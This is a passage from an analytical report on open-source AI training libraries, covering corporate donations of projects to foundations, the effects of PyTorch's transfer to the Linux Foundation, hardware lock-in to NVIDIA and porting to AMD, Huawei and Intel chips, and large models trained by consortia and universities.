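
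In the interviews, the creator of Ludwig, a machine learning tool, said he donated it so that it would survive a reorganization and his own departure from the company. He also said that developers at other companies distrust projects owned by a possible competitor, so giving up control can bring in help that a release alone would not. Clients of the consultancy that created Kedro, a tool for organizing data projects, had asked what would happen if the tool's team disappeared.

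Companies that donate software do not always get the help they want. A Kedro maintainer rejected contributions that were not good enough, and Ludwig's creator said training outsiders takes time and money. An Elyra maintainer observed that the original developers usually still do the most to drive a project after its donation.

Although the study's funding was independent, Osborne was a research contractor for the Linux Foundation at the time, which may have made maintainers more willing to talk but less willing to criticize. Companies may also keep some motives secret. The study includes only projects whose owners chose to donate them, so it cannot show why NVIDIA and others keep control of theirs. Nobody at PyTorch answered the questionnaire, and DeepSpeed was donated too late to be included.

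### Langenkamp and Yue's forecasts

*How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) looks beyond motives to the effects on research. Drawing on interviews with 23 people, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell write in a summary of the work that open software leads developers to settle on common tools, lets them try new ideas faster, and creates communities in which users become contributors and sometimes employees.

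These effects can also favour one line of research over another. PyTorch users can usually solve a problem with one web search, while users of Fast Downward, a leading tool for automated planning, often had to ask on its own forum. Researchers may therefore choose deep learning partly because its tools are better, which attracts more users and investment to those tools.

The interviews suggest that large and small companies have different motives. Large ones want to recruit, influence the field's direction and make their existing products more valuable. Startups want a community that will later pay for something else. Hugging Face gave away its language model software and became cash-flow positive in 2022 by charging for training, for running models and for advice. Small companies can afford to give software away if they find a paid service to go with it, which qualifies the prediction in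 *Open Sourcing GPTs* that they prefer to stay closed.

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also published five forecasts with probabilities. Some deadlines are still ahead, but most of the outcomes are becoming clear.

| Forecast | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and JAX will be among the top three frameworks on the website Papers with Code in January 2027, leaving out China | 75% | Impossible to score as written, because the site closed in 2025 |
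| Python will be the most popular language for machine learning in 2027 | 90% | Very likely right; all the training libraries discussed here use it |
| ONNX, a common format for describing models, will become the dominant intermediate representation | 70% | Looks wrong for large language models, which developers mostly exchange in Hugging Face's format |
| None of the five largest language models with a published size will be open, 2023–2027 | 80% | Doubtful; open models such as GLM-5.2 have hundreds of billions of parameters, and many closed developers do not publish sizes |
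| The three most popular platforms for data tools will be largely proprietary in 2027 | 70% | Hard to score without an agreed ranking |

Their broader expectation has held up better. They thought attention would shift from frameworks to the tools around them, such as compilers and software for running finished models. PyTorch and DeepSpeed developers have since put much work into compilers, and the inference engine vLLM has become important enough for the PyTorch Foundation to host it.

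### Do open frameworks strengthen their owners?

Companies that influence a field's tools might also gain power over its market. Widder, West and Whittaker argue in *Open (For Business)* (2023; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2024) that some companies use openness to entrench their dominance. They accept that open AI can make systems easier to inspect, reuse and extend. But free code does not provide the other resources needed to build a large model from scratch, which only a few organizations have. Meanwhile, the companies that release the tools can set standards for the whole field and benefit from outsiders' unpaid work.

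For PyTorch and TensorFlow, the argument is that a company releases a framework, many developers adopt it, their improvements then fit the company's own systems, and this helps the company stay ahead of its competitors. The evidence is weaker for the later claims.

Adoption is well documented, but different measures rank the libraries differently. In June 2022, Papers with Code found PyTorch in 62% of the published code for research papers, TensorFlow in 7% and JAX in 1%. In a database from January 2022, TensorFlow had 341 million downloads and PyTorch had 4.4 million. Osborne suspects that the PyTorch download figure leaves out many installations, such as those on cloud platforms.

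Zuckerberg has also said that Meta benefits from releasing its software, though he had an interest in presenting its spending as worthwhile and gave no figure for the savings. Meta gets the outside work for free, but other companies pay for much of it. Intel and Snowflake, for example, pay engineers to work on open projects because they need the software themselves.

Control over the direction of a framework is harder to establish. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell point out that an owner can influence which chips its software supports. But users can influence the owner too. TensorFlow adopted PyTorch's more intuitive programming style after developers found its own harder to learn, and Facebook tried and failed to change the licence of React, its popular web library. Meta has also given up formal control of PyTorch. Some of Osborne's interviewees saw this as an attempt to destroy TensorFlow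 by recruiting other big companies to support PyTorch, but they worked on other projects and were guessing.

The final claim, that frameworks increase their owners' market power, is an inference. In a leaked 2023 memo, someone at Google urged the company to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us", but the memo doesn't show that this strategy worked. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell call it only plausible that TensorFlow brought users to Colab, Google's online programming service. TensorFlow lost most researchers to PyTorch, yet Osborne still counted Google among the three dominant cloud companies in 2025. Google evidently didn't need to own the leading framework to hold that position.

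### The case for shared code

The opposing view is that free frameworks help everyone, including their owners' competitors. OpenAI chose PyTorch over TensorFlow and owed Meta nothing for it. EleutherAI built GPT-NeoX on code from Microsoft and NVIDIA, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory then used GPT-NeoX to train a model for science. If users dislike an owner's decisions, they can fork the code, as Nous Research did with TorchTitan. That limits what an owner can impose on users who are able to maintain a fork.

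Sharing also saves work. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell observe that developers first standardize tasks that take many detailed steps and are much the same for everyone. Their example is calculating gradients, and sharding is another. Without shared libraries, each laboratory would spend months writing the same communication code and make many of the same mistakes.

Open tools can even weaken a company's hold on its customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that publicly reusable resources can make it easier to switch to a competing model later. In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organizations argued that open model weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid dependence on one supplier. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. Weights differ from training software, but open training software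 can also make switching easier, because a team that knows PyTorch can change employers or cloud companies without learning a new framework.

Both accounts can be true, because a free library can help small groups and still help its owner more. Widder and colleagues claim that openness alone does not create meaningful competition. They do not deny that outsiders benefit, so examples of satisfied users do not refute their claim.

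Better evidence would compare what companies gain from giving this software away. Researchers could use cloud bills to check whether customers who switched from TensorFlow to PyTorch then spent less with Google. They would need to follow the same customers over time, because a company that already rents from Google may choose TensorFlow for that reason. Public review records could show whether maintainers accept code for a competitor's chips as readily as similar code for their employer's. To test whether outsiders benefit, researchers could count how many new groups trained large models after a library's release, then do the same for similar groups that could not use it. They could also use PyTorch's records to compare who contributed before and after Meta gave up control of the project.

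## What changes when a company hands a framework to a foundation?

PyTorch stayed free to use under the same licence when Meta gave it to the Linux Foundation in September 2022, but the transfer changed who could decide its future. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, distinguish access rights, which let anyone run, copy and change the code, from control rights, which let their holder decide what the project will support and who may change the project. A company can grant access rights to everyone and keep control for itself, as NVIDIA does with Megatron Core.

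### The hold-up problem

Control matters most to companies that have to invest in someone else's project before they know how its owner will treat them. Suppose a chip maker considers adapting its chips to TensorFlow, which belongs to Google, a competitor that designs its own AI chips. The work costs $10 million and would bring in $15 million from extra chip sales if Google keeps the new code working in later versions. Once the chip maker has spent the money, Google could reject its fixes, change the parts of the framework that the new code depends on, or demand something in return for cooperating. If the chip maker sees a 40% chance of losing support, it can expect only 0.6 × $15 million = $9 million, which is less than the work costs, so it stays away. Google may never have intended any harm, and both companies would have gained from the work.

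Economists call this the hold-up problem. A contract could solve it if the two companies could list everything Google would have to support, but nobody knows what models and chips will need in five years. The licence lets the chip maker keep its own version of TensorFlow, but that doesn't solve the problem either, because the chips will sell only if they work with the version customers install.

A company that only builds products with a framework runs less risk than a chip maker, because it relies on public functions that everyone uses and the owner has little reason to break. Yue and Nagle therefore predicted that when an owner gives up control, chip makers would increase their contributions more than users would. They also expected the owner to contribute less, because it would have less say in the result.

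### Rivals in company-run projects

Some rivals contribute to a company's framework despite the hold-up problem. In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied PyTorch, TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers up to 12 September 2022, when each still belonged to one company. They identified contributors' employers from email addresses, GitHub profiles and web searches, and counted two companies as collaborating if their developers changed the same file during the same release cycle. They also interviewed ten contributors from outside the host companies.

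The host companies wrote most of the code, making 84% of commits in PyTorch, 85% in TensorFlow and 91% in Transformers. In PyTorch and TensorFlow, many outside companies also worked on the same files as each other, including the competing chip makers NVIDIA and Intel. In Transformers, most of this shared work involved Hugging Face.

Some of this collaboration was private. One interviewee's team met PyTorch's maintainers every two weeks to exchange plans for coming releases. The same person, describing rivalry between AMD and NVIDIA, said that if an AMD bug slowed the team down, the team would urge Meta to confine AMD's changes to AMD's own part of the code. Meta thus had to mediate between competitors. Some proposals referred to confidential information, which made them hard for developers outside these meetings to work on.

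The consultancy Quansight contributed more to PyTorch than any company except Meta, but it was not independent of Meta, which was paying it to do the work. Other outside contributors fixed bugs they had run into at work or contributed as a hobby.

Several interviewees worried that an owner could change the licence on its own. Hugging Face had done this with text-generation-inference, its software for running models, moving from Apache 2.0 to a restrictive licence. One interviewee's start-up, which used the software commercially, joined a handful of other companies in a fork and stopped contributing to Hugging Face's projects. The owner's conduct mattered too. Interviewees praised Meta's open discussions with outsiders, while Google kept much of its planning for TensorFlow internal.

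Osborne and colleagues invited 350 people, and these accounts come from the ten who agreed to talk. The data also end just as PyTorch moved to a foundation, so they cannot show whether the companies would have behaved differently under one.

### PyTorch before and after the transfer

Yue and Nagle identified 4,138 people who had contributed code to PyTorch's repositories between April 2020 and September 2023, and recorded whether each person made a commit in each of the 42 months. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because Meta was already talking to some future members of the foundation. The percentages below, calculated from their regression results, show the share of each group that was active in an average month.

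| Group | People | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,402 | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chip makers | 265 | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 304 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 2,167 | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

The difference-in-differences method tries to separate the effect of the transfer from everything else that happened in those years by subtracting the change in a comparison group, here the people with no known company. Activity among all outside companies rose from 11.2% to 15.0%, or 3.9 percentage points, while activity in the comparison group rose 0.8 points. The remaining 3.1 points are the estimated effect, which puts outside companies about a quarter above the 12.0% they would have reached by following the comparison group. This overall estimate is not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

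The result is much clearer for chip makers, whose rate of participation doubled, a statistically significant increase. Yue and Nagle report 47%, mainly because they divide by the later rate instead of the earlier one. Intel, Google and Apple stood out. Google counts as a chip maker here because almost all its contributions concerned support for its own chips. Companies that only used PyTorch became slightly less active.

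Meta's participation jumped during the transition and then fell back to roughly its earlier level. The drop relative to the comparison group is not significant when the data start in April 2020, but it is when they start a month later. The abstract of the September 2024 version of *Igniting Innovation* (Nagle, 2024) called Meta's decrease "significant". The April 2025 draft, which appears to be the latest, calls it "small".

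Even a small decrease in Meta's output matters, because Meta made over 70% of all commits to PyTorch. Outside companies have made about 18% over the project's history. If outside companies increased their output by a quarter, PyTorch would gain about 4.5% in total, and Meta could cancel that gain by cutting its own output by about 6%. Yue and Nagle found little or no net gain in activity.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the transfer, which could have drawn chip makers to AI software no matter who governed PyTorch, so they also compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, which Google kept. Participation in TensorFlow fell by 3.5 points among chip makers and 5.3 among other outside companies. Chip makers therefore gained 1.8 points relative to the others, compared with 11.6 in PyTorch. A boom that affected both frameworks equally can't explain this 9.8-point difference.

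### Did the transfer cause the change?

The boom in interest after ChatGPT may not have affected PyTorch and TensorFlow equally. PyTorch had already overtaken TensorFlow among researchers, so a chip maker that wanted to profit from the boom would naturally have put its engineers on PyTorch. PyTorch's developers also announced version 2.0 in December 2022. Chip makers had reason to support its new compiler, work that had no counterpart in TensorFlow.

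The method also assumes that the transfer surprised outside companies, but most of the chip makers' increase in participation came before the announcement. Yue and Nagle learned from people at the foundation that Meta had discussed the plan privately for over two years and that some companies knew by spring 2022. This could explain the early increase, but there is no record of which companies knew. The founding board members are the obvious candidates, yet participation rose more among chip makers outside that group (from about 4% to 14% during the transition) than among those in it (from 15% to 22%). Some of the outsiders may also have known, since Intel and IBM joined the board in 2023. Apple had still not joined as of the 2025 draft.

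The effect is also weaker in PyTorch's main repository, the only one of the more than 70 studied where the foundation took technical control. There, the 9.8 points shrink to 6.3, which is only marginally significant, and the effect on the number of commits could be zero. Yue and Nagle consider these results equivalent to the main ones, which overstates the similarity.

Quansight complicates the finding about users. Yue and Nagle count it among the other outside companies, where it made more than twice as many commits as Microsoft, the next largest contributor. A change in what Meta paid Quansight to do would therefore look like a change in users' interest. NVIDIA contributed less after the transfer, which doesn't fit the pattern. Yue and Nagle suggest that its chips were too popular for Meta to drop and that it already had influence under Meta. This explanation is reasonable, but they arrived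 at it after seeing the data.

Meta's contributions may have declined for other reasons too. Many of its experienced contributors stopped contributing just before the announcement, three PyTorch leaders left that year, and Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November.

Yue and Nagle ruled out fairly well the alternative that chip makers had simply taken over work Meta had abandoned. They divided the code into 158 areas and compared the six months before the transition with the six months after the announcement. Chip makers' commits tended to rise in areas where Meta's rose and fall where Meta's fell, the opposite of what a takeover would produce.

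Chip makers clearly became more active around the time of the transfer, and the hold-up problem is a plausible reason. But the study covers one project and has no unaffected comparison group, so it cannot establish how much of the increase the transfer caused. Nagle's research lab also receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, although neither had a role in the analysis.

### What a foundation does not supply

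Joining the PyTorch Foundation gives a company limited power over the code. The charter, as amended in January 2026 and included in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, lets the governing board approve the budget, oversee the brand and, if four-fifths of its members agree, remove PyTorch's lead maintainer. But the board cannot manage technical work or change the code's licence or the rules for contributors, so a chip maker on the board cannot order the maintainers to accept its code. The Linux Foundation or its subsidiary holds the trademarks, so Meta can no longer take PyTorch's name elsewhere.

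The transfer also didn't immediately change who could add code. Meta runs its own products on an internal copy of PyTorch, which the public repository mirrors. For this reason, only Meta employees could merge changes as late as July 2024, according to Yue and Nagle. Engineers at other companies could propose and discuss changes.

Members' fees pay for little of the work. Under the agreement, the highest membership level costs $350,000 a year. The foundation has also given $150,000 as the price of a board seat, but that amount now buys the second level. Even the higher fee covers only about a week of PyTorch's automated tests. In February 2026, the PyTorch Foundation acknowledged that it could not sustain this testing without engineers, hardware and expertise from its members and partners.

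A company that wants PyTorch to support a new chip still has to provide machines for testing and engineers who can diagnose failed tests. The foundation cannot make another member do this, and its charter forbids it to commit more money than it has raised. DeepSpeed similarly depends on its maintainers' employers to pay for their time.

Experience at older foundations suggests that a founding company's dominance can last. Osborne and colleagues cite research showing that IBM still dominated the Eclipse Foundation's projects long after setting it up. In OpenStack, a foundation-hosted cloud project, 10% of the companies made 80% of the commits.

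### What a fork can remedy

If an owner keeps control and uses it badly, users can still fork the code. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) compares three forks that developers started after a company replaced an open licence with a restrictive one.

| Original project | Fork | Started by | First home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, a search engine | OpenSearch | New contributors | Amazon |
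| Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems | OpenTofu | New contributors | Linux Foundation |
| Redis, a database | Valkey | Existing outside contributors | Linux Foundation |

Foster identified the employers of the main contributors and found that the forks, especially those under a foundation, drew on a wider range of organizations than the originals did. Companies moved about 18 projects to restrictive licences between 2018 and 2024, but Foster found only five that led to a lasting fork.

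A fork is a good remedy for a change of licence because the last open version remains free and the companies that depend on it can share the upkeep. They cannot copy improvements that the owner later publishes under the restrictive licence, so the two versions diverge. The owner may also reconsider, as Elastic did in 2024 when it added an open licence to Elasticsearch, three years after dropping the old one.

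The risk of such a change is greatest when investors press a company that earns most of its money from one open project, as in Foster's cases. NVIDIA and Meta have little reason to restrict their training libraries because they make their money elsewhere, but a start-up whose main product is a library has more reason to do so.

Forking helps less when a company neglects a library. Anyone may continue FairScale or Colossal-AI under its licence, but they would still have to find developers who understand the code and get the latest GPUs to test it on. Valkey had an advantage because its founders had already worked on Redis. A fork of Megatron Core would lack NVIDIA's engineers and test clusters. Its developers could preserve a feature that NVIDIA had removed, such as the old code for BERT, much more easily than they could add efficient support for NVIDIA's next chip.

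A fork solves the chip maker's hold-up problem only if customers move to it and the chip maker can keep it compatible with each new release from Google.

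## Do these libraries tie their users to NVIDIA?

DeepSpeed, Megatron Core and PyTorch tie their users to NVIDIA technically, though their licences allow anyone to run them on any chip. Most of the work that makes large-scale training fast has gone into code for NVIDIA's chips, so a user who switches has to find or write replacements.

### Where the dependence lies

For each operation in a model, PyTorch starts a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. Engineers write kernels for NVIDIA GPUs in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and tune them to a particular generation of chip. Megatron Core gets many of its fastest kernels from Transformer Engine, an NVIDIA library for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and its collective operations from NCCL. Other chip makers offer counterparts:

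| Purpose | NVIDIA | AMD | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming platform | CUDA | ROCm | CANN |
| Collective operations | NCCL | RCCL | HCCL |
| Connection to PyTorch | Built in | Built in | torch_npu, an add-on |
| Megatron for its chips | Megatron Core | Primus | MindSpeed |

AMD designed its platform to resemble CUDA, so tools can translate much CUDA code automatically. Huawei's Ascend chips differ more from NVIDIA's. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that torch_npu matches each PyTorch operation to one of Huawei's own kernels.

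Some NVIDIA features are harder to replace. Normally the CPU starts every kernel, and a mixture-of-experts model uses so many small kernels that the GPU often waits for the next one. CUDA Graphs avoids this by recording a sequence of kernels once and replaying it. The recording needs arrays of fixed size, but the router sends each expert a different number of tokens every time. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes special kernels that solve this problem. AMD's GPUs can also replay recorded kernels, but somebody has to write the special kernels for them.

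Training software is also written with assumptions about how GPUs are connected. In an NVIDIA server, a switch gives each GPU its full bandwidth regardless of how many others it is communicating with. In a server with AMD's MI300X, each GPU has a separate link of 64 gigabytes per second to each of the other seven. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) reports that each GPU in a group of n therefore gets (n − 1) × 64 gigabytes per second. That is 448 for all eight but 64 for a pair, so two-way tensor parallelism, a reasonable choice on NVIDIA's servers, would use a seventh of the bandwidth on AMD's.

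### Rebuilding 4-bit training for AMD

Megatron Core's 4-bit training illustrates what porting involves. It uses Transformer Engine and NVFP4, an NVIDIA number format. AMD's MI355X also does 4-bit arithmetic, but AMD's engineers used a different format, MXFP4.

A 4-bit number can have only eight sizes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), each positive or negative. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per number. Because the scale is shared, one large number can make the software round small ones in the same group to 0. For example, if a group contains 24 and 0.7 and the scale is 4, the software stores 24 as 6, but 0.7 ÷ 4 is 0.175, which it rounds to 0.

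Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*, describe how AMD dealt with this:

1. The engineers added MXFP4 to AMD's version of Transformer Engine, which Megatron-LM can call.
2. They mixed the values in each block with a fixed formula, a Hadamard rotation, which spreads a large value over the whole block. The rotations cancel out when the chip multiplies two matrices.
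3. They wrote one kernel that rotates, scales, rounds and packs the numbers, because separate kernels would have to write every intermediate result to memory.
4. They wrote the matrix multiplication in assembly language and prepared a table of the best settings for each matrix shape in the model.

The engineers also had to find a 4-bit recipe that still let models learn. Random rounding and randomized rotations, which NVIDIA uses in its own 4-bit recipe, did not keep training stable, but a fixed rotation did. The engineers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model entirely in 4 bits. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter one reached the required quality only after they switched to 8 bits partway through. Porting this one feature therefore took research as well as programming, but AMD's customers can now use the result without repeating the work.

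### Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed on other chips

Primus lets users run Megatron-LM, Megatron Bridge and TorchTitan on AMD GPUs with one set of commands. A companion library supplies faster kernels without changing the frameworks' code.

Zyphra, an AI company, went further when it trained ZAYA1-base, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters, in a project with IBM and AMD. Anthony and colleagues used a heavily modified fork of Megatron-LM, parts of Primus and their own kernels for normalization and the optimizer. They also chose the model's dimensions to suit the matrix shapes that ran fastest in their tests on the MI300X. The GPU's 192 gigabytes of memory let them use only data parallelism with stage 1 of ZeRO in the main phase of training, so the slow links between pairs of GPUs hardly mattered.

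Huawei's MindSpeed adapts Megatron-LM to Ascend chips. The company's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which describes training a mixture-of-experts model on these chips, cites both libraries. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives the clearest example of how much tuning such chips can need. The institute's engineers continued training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a finished model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. An openly available recipe reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 11.67%, and the engineers raised it to 34.22% by improving parallelism and coordination with the CPUs and adding new kernels.

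The chips already handled ordinary matrix multiplication well, keeping their matrix units more than 90% busy. They were less efficient at DeepSeek-V4's sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. It took about a quarter of the computing time, mostly because the arithmetic units sat idle while the chips collected scattered data. The usual way of dividing training among chips didn't suit the cluster either. Expert parallelism, the main communication problem on H100 servers, took only 7.6% of the time on Huawei's fast links, while pipeline parallelism took 19.2%.

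DeepSpeed has the longest list of supported hardware. The PyTorch Foundation names NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs, Intel's Gaudi chips and Huawei's Ascend. Some of this support includes hardware-specific optimizations. In May 2026, the DeepSpeed project announced that ZeRO stage 3 could use AMD GPUs' separate data-moving hardware for its collective operations, which leaves the arithmetic units free.

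Intel engineers nevertheless wrote a new library, Optimus, to train models on Aurora, a US supercomputer with Intel GPUs. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 220-billion-parameter model trained on 12,288 GPU tiles (each GPU has two) kept about 90% of the speed per tile it had on 384. Custom kernels and a new way of sharding the optimizer made training up to 1.71 times as fast.

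PyTorch's developers are trying to make kernels portable. Helion, a language for writing them, can compile the same attention kernel for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and for TPUs, Google's AI chips. The PyTorch Foundation reports that on both chips it was faster than a leading kernel written specifically for that chip. The result covers only one operation, though attention is among the hardest to write well.

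### JAX, MaxText and Levanter

Google's JAX framework leaves most of the communication between chips to a compiler, XLA. Megatron-LM's programmers had to write the all-reduces themselves, but a JAX user can write each block as if for one chip and specify only how to divide each array. If the user splits the matrices the way Megatron-LM does, XLA detects that each chip will have only a partial sum and inserts the all-reduce. The user can instead divide the matrices among the data-parallel chips without changing the model's code, and XLA can then insert the all-gathers that FSDP would need.

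XLA can compile programs for TPUs and for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, so a JAX model is less tied to one type of chip. Making it run fast still takes work, because the compiler sometimes produces wasteful communication that users have to find and replace by hand, and the fastest attention kernels are specific to each chip.

MaxText is Google's open-source library for training language models in JAX. Users choose a model and its parallelism in a settings file, and Google encourages them to fork the code for their own projects. The Korean internet company Kakao adapted MaxText to train its Kanana models.

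Levanter, from Stanford University, gives every dimension of an array a name, such as "batch" or "heads", so researchers can shard a dimension by name instead of tracking its position. The Marin project, which develops models in the open, used Levanter and TPUs to train models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, the smaller on more than 12 trillion tokens.

Most users outside Google rent TPUs through Google Cloud. Researchers can also apply to Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends them chips for free and expects them to share their results publicly. They still pay for other cloud services, such as storage. A group that relies on this programme avoids NVIDIA's prices but depends on Google to renew its access.

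### The same model on different chips

The best public comparisons come from MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies submit their own results. The tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, so fast arithmetic doesn't help if it is too inaccurate for the model to reach that quality.

| Round | Task | AMD chip | NVIDIA chip | Result |
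|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Fine-tuning a language model | MI325X | H200 | About equal |
| June 2026 | Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B | MI355X | B200 | AMD within 5% |
| June 2026 | Pretraining Llama 3.1 8B | MI355X | B200 | AMD within 6% |

The first result comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* and the other two from AMD (2026). Partners using their own machines came within 6% of AMD's 2026 times, so the results do not depend on one specially prepared server. But AMD chose the comparison, and NVIDIA's newer GB300 was in the same round.

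The 2026 comparisons also used only eight GPUs on each side, so they provide little evidence about large clusters. In the same round, the cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to the required quality in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s, according to MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). NVIDIA also lists a run of Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GB200s. AMD did not submit results for either model. The largest run on AMD chips was Oracle's, which trained an image model on 512 MI300Xs. AMD's announcement describes this run as equal in size to NVIDIA's largest MLPerf Training submission, but that is true only of the image test.

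TPUs are harder to judge because in 2025 Google entered them only in an image test, and its 2026 entry, for DeepSeek-V3, ran on chips connected by NVIDIA's NVLink.

Independent tests have been less favourable to AMD than its own. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) found, after five months of testing, that the MI300X's training speed fell well short of its specifications. AMD's software has improved a lot since then. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compared AMD's MI355X with NVIDIA's B200 on inference, which means running a trained model. The MI355X has 1.5 times as much memory but fell behind when the chips served many requests at once. The analysts attributed this to kernels that AMD still had to optimize. Inference differs from training, but AMD may have a similar weakness in both: it does well with familiar models on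 one server but has shown fewer good results with large mixture-of-experts models.

### Large models trained without NVIDIA

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, so a company can clearly reach the frontier without NVIDIA's chips. Several others have trained large models on alternatives:

| Model | Developer | Parameters (used per token) | Chips | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | Over 50,000 Chinese accelerators | Not named |
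| Xing 4 | China Telecom | 285 billion (17 billion) | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Huawei's MindSpore |
| Mula-220B | Intel | 220 billion (10 billion) | Up to 12,288 Intel GPU tiles | Optimus |
| ZAYA1-74B-Preview | Zyphra | 74 billion (4 billion) | AMD MI300Xs | Zyphra's own |

Mula-220B was a demonstration trained on only 100 billion tokens. Zyphra's *ZAYA1-74B-Preview* describes a much longer run of about 15 trillion tokens in pretraining and another 3 trillion afterwards.

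LongCat-2.0 is the largest example in the table. Its developer, the Chinese delivery company Meituan, used no NVIDIA hardware, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. Meituan trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, according to the *LongCat-2.0* model card. At six FLOPs per active parameter per token, the training took about 10²⁵ FLOPs, a little over a quarter of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B on NVIDIA GPUs two years earlier.

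China Telecom's engineers adapted both the model and the training method to their chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) explains that the Ascend 910C is strong at matrix multiplication but weaker at simpler operations and at moving data. The engineers therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. Doing without pipeline parallelism gained another 16.1%. They used the ideas behind PyTorch's FSDP to implement sharding in MindSpore, Huawei's general framework, which shows that methods from the open libraries can be used on other chips without the libraries' code.

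### What switching costs

Whether leaving NVIDIA saves a team money depends on how much computing it buys. If another company's chips made a training run 20% cheaper after allowing for differences in speed, a start-up with a $200,000 budget would save $40,000, enough to pay an experienced engineer for a few months at most. A company that spends $50 million would save $10 million, enough to pay a whole team to write kernels and fix problems.

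Newcomers are therefore still strongly tied to NVIDIA, though less than in 2024. Someone who wants to fine-tune a well-known Llama model on one AMD server can use Primus and expect nearly the speed of a B200. With a new kind of model or an unusual chip, they may have to wait for the chip maker to supply the kernels. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges substantial help from engineers at Sugon, the hardware supplier, in training an image model on 224 Chinese accelerators. A customer with eight chips is unlikely to get that much help. JAX on TPUs is the other practical alternative, especially for researchers whom Google accepts into its free programme.

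For a company with its own engineers, the main obstacle to leaving NVIDIA is the cost of adapting the software. Zyphra was able to keep much of Megatron-LM and replace the parts that ran badly on AMD's chips. Chinese companies also have a reason to pay for such work because US export controls restrict their access to NVIDIA's best GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that Huawei took part in the DeepSeek-V4-Pro project, which used at least 1,000 chips.

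AI may make switching easier for both groups. The Shenzhen engineers built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to tune their slowest kernels, and Helion's developers use language models to find good kernel settings about ten times as efficiently as before. Kernels take so much specialist labour that automating this work would weaken NVIDIA's advantage more than another open-source licence could.

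## Who outside the largest companies has trained big models with these libraries?

Research consortia, universities, non-profits and start-ups have used open-source training software to train models larger than GPT-NeoX-20B. The four runs described here used NVIDIA GPUs. Two of the teams avoided the largest expense by using public supercomputers.

### BLOOM

BigScience, an international group of researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, in 2022. The group trained it on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that training took about three and a half months on 384 A100 GPUs in 48 servers, or 1,082,990 GPU-hours. The team kept four more servers in reserve because it expected hardware failures.

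BigScience trained BLOOM with Megatron-DeepSpeed on 350 billion tokens of data in 46 languages and 13 programming languages, according to the model card reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023). At 16 bytes per parameter, the model states take up 2.8 terabytes, more than four times the GPU memory of one server, so BigScience had to split each copy of the model across several servers. Microsoft and NVIDIA had already written the code for that and used it on a model three times as large.

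### Apertus

Switzerland's two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). In September 2025 they released versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with the training code and data preparation scripts. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens with a fork of Megatron-LM. CSCS granted the project time on its supercomputer Alps, where the run used between 2,048 and 4,096 GH200 superchips.

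The team used Megatron-LM for parallelism. Each Alps server has four GPUs, so the team used 4-way tensor parallelism and adjusted the pipeline and data parallelism to the number of GPUs available. The team also added its own activation function (the nonlinear step in each feed-forward block), a newer optimizer and a training objective that discourages the model from memorizing text. The activation function did not work with PyTorch's compiler in some software versions, so engineers at CSCS wrote a GPU kernel for it.

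Most of the trouble came from the layers beneath the library. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, recount several examples:

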